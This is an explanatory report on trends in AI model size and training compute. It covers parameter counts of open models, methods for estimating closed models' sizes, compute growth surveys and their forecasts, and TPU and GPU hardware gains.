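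Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the information page for the company's newest model, gives 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones.

| Model | Year | Total parameters (billion) | Active parameters (billion) | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-C | 2021 | 1,571 | 1.6 | 0.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1,040 | 32.6 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 | 13 | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |
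| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 552 | 8 for input, 16 for output | 1.4% or 2.9% |

Published sizes have passed Switch's 1.6 trillion parameters, but not by much. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is roughly the same size as Switch, and Kimi K3 is 1.8 times as large. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight release when its parameters came out in July 2026. Earlier models had also passed Switch. WuDao 2.0 did so within months, and in October 2021 another Chinese team published a paper on M6-10T, a model with several trillion parameters according to the paper's title.

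The largest published model size grew by about 11% a year over the five and a half years from Switch to Kimi K3. If it had doubled every year instead, it would have reached about 70 trillion parameters by the middle of 2026.

Active parameters, those used for each token, followed a different trend. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model of 2026, sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts. It uses about 65 times as many parameters per token as Switch did, but fewer than the 175 billion GPT-3 used in 2020.

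The size of DeepSeek's models moved in both directions within a single year. V4.1-Flash has almost twice as many parameters as V4-Flash, but only about a third as many as V4-Pro. In September, DeepSeek began using V4.1-Flash to answer requests meant for V4-Pro until a new Pro model is ready. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company reports that in its own tests the smaller model performs about as well as V4-Pro before the final stages of training.

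Larger models may be coming, though the evidence is second-hand. *DeepSeek下一波大模型被指即将问世* (2026), from the Chinese technology news outlet 快科技, lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at 2.4 trillion parameters. Another 快科技 article, *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026), cites a report from The Information that DeepSeek was training a model with 2 trillion parameters and planned one with 8 trillion.

### Estimating the size of closed models from what they know

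OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so lists of parameter counts may omit the world's largest model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, April 2026) proposed estimating the sizes of these models from how many obscure facts they can recall. A model has to store a fact such as the year a small museum opened, because it cannot work it out as it can the answer to a sum. Earlier experiments suggest that a language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so storing more facts takes more parameters.

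Li wrote 1,400 questions with the help of AI systems and public databases. Some ask when an institution was founded, and others ask for a named computer scientist's field and a piece of their work. The questions are divided into seven levels of difficulty according to which of six models, of increasing size, answer them correctly. For example, a question belongs to the third level if the third-smallest model answers it correctly and the second-smallest does not.

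Li then plotted the scores of open-weight models against their known sizes and fitted a straight line:

A = α × log₁₀(N) + β

Here A is a model's score and N is its parameter count in billions. Turning the formula round gives an estimated size for any closed model that answers the questions:

N = 10^((A − β) / α)

The first version used 89 open-weight models to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters. That estimate spread widely online, but checks did not support it.

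Two outside researchers reran the analysis and found a mismatch between the paper and its code. The scoring subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed badly could score below zero on a difficulty level. According to the paper, such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more often when they don't know the answer. Their higher scores made the fitted line flatter, so a closed model's lead over the open ones translated into a much larger difference in size.

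The reviewers also judged 131 of the questions ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers shared a name. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The reviewers did not consider this estimate reliable either. The corrected line fitted the models of known size less well than the original, so a good fit did not show which scoring rule was right.

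The method's author accepted the criticism and reported that different reasonable choices led to estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

Li's revised version of the paper no longer penalises wrong answers, drops 89 defective questions and uses 93 open-weight models. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. But only two of the models used to fit the line have more than about a trillion parameters, so the estimates for the largest closed models are based on very little data.

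The size estimates are also sensitive to small errors in the score. In the revised version, a tenfold increase in parameters adds 15.9 percentage points, so a five-point error changes the estimated size by a factor of two. Refusals can easily cause an error that large, because they score the same as missing knowledge. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is about 1.3 trillion parameters, while the estimate for the later Opus 4.8 is only 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats such figures as lower bounds.

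DeepSeek's results are also in some tension with Li's premise. Li found no measurable improvement over time in how many facts open-weight models of a given size recall, but DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash has world knowledge comparable to V4-Pro's with about a third of the parameters. The standard tests DeepSeek used may not cover the obscure facts that Li asks about, or V4-Pro may store fewer facts than it could. If the second explanation is right, recall is a less reliable guide to size than Li assumes.

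Nikolić estimated only minimum sizes. His method gives a model short fragments from 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and asks for the next word. Larger models have memorised more of these texts. For 16 mixture-of-experts models of known size, the minimums were all correct but ranged from 11% to 86% of the true total. Among closed models, he estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 has at least 433 billion parameters and GPT-4o at least 111 billion. The GPT-4o minimum is compatible with Erdil's estimate of 200 billion, but also with a much larger model.

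### How Erdil's forecasts have fared

In December 2024, Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, because the change of scaling law could happen only once and he doubted that demand would jump so sharply again. He expected the next generation of models in the first half of 2025 and gave an 80% chance that most of them would have more parameters than GPT-4.

Nobody outside the companies can confirm whether the forecast is right. Li's revised estimates are about 2 trillion parameters for GPT-5, 3 trillion for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.85 trillion for Claude Opus 4.1. Two of the three estimates are above 1.8 trillion, but both of their 90% ranges include that figure. The evidence suggests only that the forecast is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong.

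Erdil also gave a 60% chance that model sizes would grow less than tenfold over the following three years. He calculated that a 100-trillion-parameter model would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens, and guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that spent longer reasoning.

The three years run until 2028, and growth so far is well under tenfold. Li's central estimate for GPT-5.5 is 2.3 times the one for GPT-5, and the 8-trillion-parameter model that DeepSeek reportedly plans would be five times the size of V4-Pro. Kimi, however, grew 2.7-fold in about a year, and at that pace it would grow about 20-fold in three years.

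## Surveys of training compute: growth rates and how earlier extrapolations fared

Surveys of training compute measure the arithmetic used to train models, which parameter counts don't capture. They consistently find that compute has grown much faster than Moore's law since about 2010, but their estimates of the growth rate differ. One well-known estimate is that compute doubled every 3.4 months. Another, covering the three years after that estimate's period, finds less than one doubling in total.

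### Estimating compute when the developer discloses little

Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training compute, so surveys depend on estimates. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published in 2018, uses two methods that later surveys kept. If a paper describes the network in enough detail, the researcher counts the operations. Otherwise, the researcher multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilization, usually 33%.

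For AlexNet the OpenAI researchers could do both. The network performs 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image and went through 1.2 million images 90 times. Each step is two operations, and the backward pass triples the total:

1.2 × 10⁶ images × 90 passes × 0.75 × 10⁹ steps × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The hardware identity gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is almost the same. The methods agreed less closely for a project that trained 12,800 networks in search of a better design, giving 1.9 × 10²¹ and 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. The researchers aimed only to be accurate to within a factor of 2 or 3.

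GPT-4 shows how far outsiders can get with a leak. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, according to which OpenAI trained the model on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At 33% utilization:

25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

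Epoch AI estimates 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The match provides less support than an independent estimate would, because Epoch AI's hardware details also came second-hand and may come from the same leak.

When even the hardware is secret, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's benchmark scores, based on how much compute usually goes with similar scores. Image and video models have no standard benchmarks, so it uses measures such as which outputs people prefer. Estimating compute from performance is the least reliable method, because a better-designed model can get the same score with less compute. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on many tasks but probably took less compute to train.

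### Fitting a trend line

If compute grows by the same factor every year, it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Researchers therefore take the logarithm of each model's compute and fit the line

log₁₀(C) = a + b × t

where C is the compute in FLOP, t is the release date in years, and b is the growth in orders of magnitude per year. The fit chooses the a and b that make the squared vertical distances between the models and the line as small as possible. The yearly growth factor is then 10^b, and the doubling time in months is 12 × log₁₀(2) ÷ b, or about 3.6 ÷ b. A slope of 0.6 means growth of about 4 times a year and a doubling every six months.

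Sevilla and colleagues used the bootstrap to put error bars on the slope. They drew 1,000 random samples from their list of models, allowing the same model to appear more than once, and refitted the line to each sample. In every sample, they multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 to allow for errors in the estimates. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting slopes.

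Errors in compute estimates distort growth rates much more over short periods. If the estimate for the last model is three times too high, the yearly growth factor rises by only 12% when the first model came out ten years earlier, because 3^(1/10) is about 1.12, but by 73% when it came out two years earlier. For February 2022 to May 2024 alone, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4 times a year, with a wide 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8.

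The error bars in surveys of compute don't account for a bad choice of models. Like the surveys of model size, these surveys generally use "notable" models. A new paper hasn't had time to collect the 1,000 citations that can make a model notable, so Sevilla and colleagues chose models from 2020 onwards by their own judgement. They also dropped five models with unusually little compute for their date. Their list favours academic papers in English, and it can't include models that companies never announced. Epoch AI now also counts models with a million monthly users as notable, which adds commercial products that few academics cite.

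A constant bias in a survey shifts the trend line up or down, but only a bias that changes over time alters its slope. Companies have become more secretive about their largest models, so surveys may be missing more of the compute used in recent years and therefore understating growth.

The choice of start year makes little difference to the estimated growth rate for notable models in general. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 5.6 months when they started from 2010 and every 5.7 months when they started from 2012. They preferred 2010 because researchers were already training large networks on GPUs before AlexNet. The choice of dates matters a great deal for frontier models, and most of the disagreement between surveys is about these models.

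### A doubling every 3.4 months, then a stall

OpenAI plotted 15 systems that were well known and used a lot of compute for their time. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used the most compute, about 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. That is 18.2 doublings in the 61 months from September 2012 to October 2017, or one every 3.4 months, equivalent to about 11.5-fold growth a year. An addendum covering 1959 to 2012 found a doubling time of about two years, close to Moore's law.

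The OpenAI researchers attributed most of the growth to people finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, while large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. The researchers thought the trend could continue for several more years given the economic incentive, but expected cost to stop it eventually. Within two months, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at this rate would soon become unaffordable.

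*AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) found that the record for training compute doubled less than once from 2018 to 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Staying on the 2018 trend would have required training a model with about 100 times GPT-3's compute, which Lyzhov estimated would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

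Sevilla and colleagues summarise this result as a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020. The estimates imply 1.5-fold growth in the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, or one doubling every 53 months. But two models less than three years apart can't establish the growth rate. If AlphaGo Zero used half its estimated compute, for example, the growth becomes threefold and the doubling time falls to 20 months.

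### Three eras, or one trend with an outlier

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems, about eight times as many as OpenAI had, and divided them into three eras. From 1952 to 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months for most models. A separate group of large-scale models appeared in late 2015, starting with an early version of AlphaGo. These used around 100 times as much compute as other models of the time, but their compute doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months.

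This division explains both earlier results. A line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero starts in the ordinary group and ends in the large-scale one, so its slope includes the jump between the groups, while a line from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 stays within the large-scale group. OpenAI's figure was about right for the period it covered. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted a single line to their own models from September 2012 to December 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, with an interval from 2.8 to 6.2.

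A simpler reading is that a single trend slowed down after 2017. Sevilla and colleagues considered this but preferred two groups, partly because a big change in funding could explain the jump, though they said they weren't confident. They first picked out the large-scale models by eye and then set a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection. The slope for the large-scale group comes from only 16 models, so the slower growth could be noise.

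In 2024 Epoch AI surveyed training compute again, with three times as many estimates. The compute used to train notable models had grown by 4.1 times a year since 2010, with a 90% interval from 3.7 to 4.6, almost exactly the rate in the 2022 survey. For frontier models, Epoch AI replaced the threshold with a simpler rule, including a model if it was among the ten with the most compute when it came out. By this definition, compute grew by 5.3 times a year from 2010 to 2024, but growth slowed around 2018 to about 4.2 times a year.

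The estimate of 4.2 times a year since 2018 excludes AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Including them lowers the estimate to 3.3 times a year. Excluding them is defensible, since no other 2017 model used nearly as much compute and for years nobody trained anything similar at that scale. Still, the estimate is imprecise if two models can change it this much.

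The training compute of notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from June 2017 to May 2024, mostly because they started small and caught up with the largest systems in other fields around 2020, when GPT-3 came out. After that, the compute of the ten largest language models grew by a factor of about 5 a year. A forecaster who used the faster rate today would badly overestimate future growth.

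Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. This estimate covers the five largest models at any time and has a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year. For notable models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4 times a year.

| Survey | Models covered | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
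|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known, compute-heavy systems | 2012–2018 | 11.5 times | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov | Largest runs | 2018–2020 | under 1.4 times | over 24 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Notable models, without the large-scale group | 2010–2022 | 4.3 times | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale group | 2015–2022 | 2.3 times | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1 times | 5.9 months |
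| Epoch AI | Ten largest models at any time | 2018–2024 | 4.2 times | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI | Five largest language models at any time | since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |

The extreme rates come from short periods that begin or end around the time of AlphaGo Zero. Surveys of many models over long periods give growth rates between 4 and 5 times a year. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a lower rate, 3.5 times a year, based on a line fitted to just twelve frontier models from 2012 to 2026. The first and last models alone, at about 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, imply growth of nearly 5 times a year, so the result depends heavily on which models are included in between. The 2026 value is also an assumption, and it is lower than Epoch AI's estimate for a 2025 model.

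### Testing the 2018 rate

That 2025 model is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI. Epoch AI describes its training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That figure is a direct test of the 2018 rate.

The starting point is AlphaGo Zero, at 300,000 times AlexNet's compute:

300,000 × 5 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

From October 2017 to July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, is 93 months. At 3.4 months per doubling, that makes 93 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 27.4 doublings, or growth of 2^27.4 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁸ times. The trend therefore gives:

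1.5 × 10²³ × 1.7 × 10⁸ ≈ 2.6 × 10³¹ FLOP

This is about 51,000 times Grok 4's compute, a gap too large for any plausible error in the Grok 4 estimate to explain. Even a somewhat slower trend, with compute doubling every 4 months, would give a result about 3,000 times too high.

A run of 2.6 × 10³¹ FLOP was not possible in 2025. At the energy efficiency that *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* assumes for 2026, it would use as much electricity as Belgium does in about 90 years. The lowest of that paper's three future scenarios reaches runs of this size in 2035.

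The OpenAI researchers never forecast as far ahead as 2025, and they said that past trends could not show how long growth would last. Comparing their growth rate with later models therefore tests only the rate and the assumption, by anyone who treated it as a law, that it would continue. Training compute actually increased about 3,300 times from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, or 2.8 times a year. This is below the surveys' 4 to 5 times a year because AlphaGo Zero was so far above the trend in 2017.

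Extrapolating the slower growth rates has been more accurate. Epoch AI started from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020 and projected training compute forward at fourfold and fivefold growth per year. For GPT-4's release in March 2023, this gives 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with an estimated actual figure of 2 × 10²⁵. For Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it gives 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵, compared with an estimated 5 × 10²⁵.

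Epoch AI had already used GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra to work out the growth rates, so this isn't quite a forecast. A forecaster in mid-2020 would have had only earlier data, in which training compute grew 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for frontier ones. Extended to March 2023, these rates give between about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 falls inside this range, but after less than three years the top of the range is nearly ten times the bottom.

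### Where the growth since 2018 came from

The 2018 rate was unsustainable because so little of it came from better chips. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of the slower growth since. Epoch AI measured separate growth rates for chip speed, number of chips and training time, which show how much each contributed.

Because the three factors multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide the credit. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so each factor's share is its own logarithm divided by the total:

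ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 ≈ 0.344 + 0.525 + 0.425 = 1.294

| Source of growth | Factor per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 0.344 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 0.525 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 0.425 | 33% |

Over seven years, these rates would make chips about 11 times faster, clusters about 39 times larger and training runs about 20 times longer. Together, that is roughly 8,600 times as much compute, compared with about 11 times from faster chips alone.

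The ranges for the number of chips and for training time overlap, so larger clusters may not have contributed more than longer runs. The share for chip speed is more certain. Faster chips would account for at most about 35% of the growth, with chip speed at the top of its range and the other two factors at the bottom, and at least 21% with the extremes reversed.

Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference when it counted the top 5 or top 15 models instead of the top 10, although the number of chips accounted for 48% of growth among the top 5, compared with 40% among the top 10. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raised the estimated growth in chip speed to 1.6 times a year. If the other two rates stayed the same, chip speed would account for about a third of growth.

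Missing data is a bigger weakness. Many developers disclose only some of the three quantities, so each trend comes from a slightly different set of models. As a result, the product of the three rates is 3.6, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly. Epoch AI did not count utilization, which would account for about 7% of growth, with a range from 0% to 12%.

These shares may not hold in the future, because training time can't keep growing by half every year. Epoch AI expects that an end to this increase could slow the growth of training compute after 2027 unless developers make up for it with more chips.

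### From GPT-4 to Grok 4

The growth since GPT-4 gives a check on the present trend. From 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023 to 5 × 10²⁶ in July 2025 is a 25-fold increase in 2.3 years:

25^(1/2.32) ≈ 4.0 times a year

This rate is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range of 4 to 6 times a year. But if the estimate for GPT-4 is wrong by a factor of 3, the rate could be anywhere from 2.5 to 6.4 times a year. Grok 4's figure is also uncertain. According to Transformer, some observers suggested that xAI had completed a 10²⁷ FLOP run, while other estimates were closer to 10²⁶.

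OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 were both released in February 2025, between GPT-4 and Grok 4. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow estimates that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. That would be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or growth of a little over 3 times a year. Epoch AI counts Grok 3 as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests that it either has a lower estimate for GPT-4.5 or dates it slightly later. xAI led in training compute in 2025, so a trend through the largest models now depends a good deal on one company's choices.

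The rate of 5 times a year applies to the models with the most compute, but most of the best-performing models used much less. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or less than about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One of them is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a rare disclosure recorded by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that the model would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth exceeded three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its rivals on benchmarks.

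### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Earlier generations of GPT each used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have used more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has not published compute figures for either model.

The main reason is a change in training methods. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text, and then post-training, which shapes how it answers. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Their post-training relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to successful answers.

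At first, reinforcement learning improved models much more per dollar than pretraining did. Tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it cost about a hundredth as much. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of ordinary post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning post-training. The tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks, but even a threefold saving would have given developers a strong reason to use the techniques.

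OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, or trained a smaller model for longer until it matched GPT-4.5's compute. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning at that scale needs many experiments and a large supply of good problems, and both take longer with a bigger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023.

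Chips were also in short supply. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, probably more. Such a run would have tied up about half of the company's chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve users and test ideas. Josh You thought this "would be pretty irresponsible."

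Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for this kind of post-training grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from a hundredth of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months, and tripling it again after that would greatly increase the total compute budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

The change also makes training compute harder to define. A company can use a large model to write training text for a small one, and it isn't clear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. Surveys that count only the final training run will show slower growth if developers move work into earlier steps like this. GPT-5 may have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if research experiments are included.

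### What the trend implies for late 2026

From Grok 4's release to December 2026 is 17 months. At 5 times a year, the largest run would by then reach:

5 × 10²⁶ × 5^(17/12) ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The low end of Epoch AI's interval, 4 times a year, gives 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the high end, 6 times a year, gives 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Nobody has published a reliable estimate for a model close to this size. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026. No post in its *Our latest work* up to early December gives the training compute of a closed model from 2026, so the trend is unconfirmed for these models.

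Limited evidence hints at growth below 5 times a year. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos, which it announced in April 2026, with around 10²⁷ FLOP. He based this on Anthropic's overall supply of chips. Growth of 5 times a year from Grok 4 would have given about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by April, so his guess is a little below the trend, but the difference is well within the guess's uncertainty. Josh You told Transformer in 2025 that he expected no pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. If the record reaches that level, twice Grok 4's, only in January 2027, it will have grown about 1.6 times a year. However, his forecast covers only pretraining, and reinforcement learning could add a lot to the total.

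For GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, OpenAI has revealed part of the hardware side. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Neither he nor Nvidia's chief executive gave the training time. The chips are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, with a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each for 16-bit numbers. Assuming 33% utilization and 100 days:

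100,000 chips × 100 days × 86,400 seconds × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.33 ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That would put Astra slightly above Grok 4. The trend for September 2026 is about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The same chips would need about 15 months to reach that, or half that time if OpenAI did all the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers. Astra is probably below the trend unless the run was very long or used far more than 100,000 chips. But it would have passed GPT-4.5's estimated compute in about a month, so Epoch AI's prediction for GPT-6 has probably come true.

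## Hardware specifications: how much faster chips became

Epoch AI's figure for growth in chip speed, 1.41 times a year, covers frontier models from 2018 onwards. By then, developers of large models had already made the biggest hardware change of the period, moving from central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, to accelerators. The cat network ran on CPUs, so any comparison that starts with it has to include that change.

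### The cat network on three machines

Google trained the cat network with DistBelief, software designed for clusters of thousands of machines (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012, *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*). Few other researchers had anything similar. A group at Stanford and Nvidia, including Andrew Ng, who had worked on the cat network, instead built a GPU cluster of 16 servers with four GTX 680 gaming cards in each (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*). With well-optimised code, each card could run at about 1 TFLOP/s (10¹² FLOP/s) on 32-bit numbers.

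Communication was a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. If each GPU keeps its own copy of a network with 250 million parameters (one gigabyte), it can compute updates to them in milliseconds per image, but sending those updates to another machine over ordinary Ethernet takes at least 8 seconds. The researchers therefore divided the network itself, so that each GPU handled the neurons for one region of the picture and all the GPUs worked on the same 96 images at once. The GPUs mostly needed to exchange values near the borders between regions, and they did so over a much faster connection.

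The first version of the code reached only 0.3 TFLOP/s per card, because each neuron took input from its own patch of the image and the resulting matrix was mostly zeros. The researchers grouped the neurons into blocks that shared a patch, which turned the job into many small, dense matrix multiplications and sped up the main calculations to between 0.7 and 0.9 TFLOP/s.

With all 16 servers, the group trained a network of 11.2 billion parameters. One pass through 10 million images took about 17 hours. The first of the network's three stages trained quickly and the other two needed two passes each, so the whole job took about 68 hours. Coates and colleagues described the network as 6.5 times larger than Google's, which implies that Google's had 1.7 billion parameters. Popular Science's *Stanford's Artificial Neural Network Is The Biggest Ever* gave the same figure for Google's network, known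 as the cat network. The original paper on the cat network gives one billion, which makes the new network 11 times larger.

The group also repeated the cat experiment, and reported that three servers could train a billion-parameter network in a couple of days. The claim holds up on a rough check. The repeat network had 1.8 billion parameters, so by the rule of six one pass through the images takes:

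6 × 1.8 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Three servers held 12 cards. At 0.8 TFLOP/s each, the cards would finish a pass in just over three hours, leaving ample time for several passes and considerable waiting. The parameters would take up about 7 of the cards' combined 48 gigabytes of memory.

The result was similar to Google's, though the experiment was not an exact copy. The best face neuron classified 88.2% of the test pictures correctly and the best cat neuron 73.0%, compared with 81.7% and 74.8% in Google's experiment. The two experiments used different test pictures, so the small gap for cats means little. The 11.2-billion-parameter network did slightly worse than the smaller one, at 86.5% for faces and 69.4% for cats.

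The repeat also helps narrow the estimate of the cat network's training compute. Twelve cards running at 0.8 TFLOP/s for two days can do at most 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a fiftieth of the ceiling calculated from Google's 16,000 cores. Unless Google made many more passes through its images, the cat network's compute was probably in the lower half of its estimated range.

The Register (2013) repeated an estimate from Wired that Google's machines cost about $1 million and the GPU system about $20,000. At a launch price of around $500 each, the 64 cards in the full cluster alone would have cost $32,000, so the $20,000 figure probably refers to three servers. Hardly any of the 50-fold saving came from chips improving over time, because gaming cards of similar speed were already on sale when Google ran its experiment.

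### Why accelerators are so much faster

Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, traced the advantage to energy use. When a CPU multiplies matrices, it spends very little energy on the arithmetic and most of it on control circuits and on moving numbers in and out of storage.

Google's TPU avoids much of this with a matrix unit, a grid of multipliers wired to their neighbours. The numbers from one matrix stay in the grid while the numbers from the other flow through it. Each multiplier does its calculation and passes the incoming number to the next. The chip therefore fetches a number once and uses it more than 100 times. Jouppi, who helped design the TPU, said this cut the energy overhead per calculation more than tenfold.

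Until around 2004, engineers could lower a chip's voltage whenever they made its transistors smaller, so the power used by each square millimetre stayed about the same. After this pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down, chips could still hold more transistors, but running them all at full speed produced more and more heat. Energy therefore became much more important, because a design that used less of it per calculation could do more calculations within the same power limit.

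### Five generations of TPU

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives specifications for the five generations of TPU that Google built for training. BF16 and FP8 are 16-bit and 8-bit number formats.

| | TPU v2 | TPU v3 | TPU v4 | TPU v5p | Ironwood | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | |
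| Peak BF16 speed per chip (TFLOP/s) | 46 | 123 | 275 | 459 | 2,307 | 50 times |
| Peak 8-bit speed per chip (TFLOP/s) | none | none | none | 459 | 4,614 | 100 times v2's BF16 speed |
| Memory per chip (GiB) | 16 | 32 | 32 | 96 | 192 | 12 times |
| Memory bandwidth per chip (GB/s) | 700 | 900 | 1,200 | 2,765 | 7,300 | 10 times |
| Chips per pod | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,960 | 9,216 | 36 times |
| Peak BF16 speed per pod (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) | 0.012 | 0.13 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 21.3 | 1,800 times |
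| Pod power, relative to v2 | 1 | 5.6 | 20 | 67 | 123 | 123 times |

In BF16, a single TPU chip became 50 times faster in eight years, an average of 1.63 times a year. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have made it 16 times faster. Speed rose unevenly, increasing tenfold over the six years from v2 to v5p and then fivefold in the last two.

The sources of the gain follow from how a matrix unit works. Each multiplier does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle:

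peak speed = number of multipliers × 2 × clock rate

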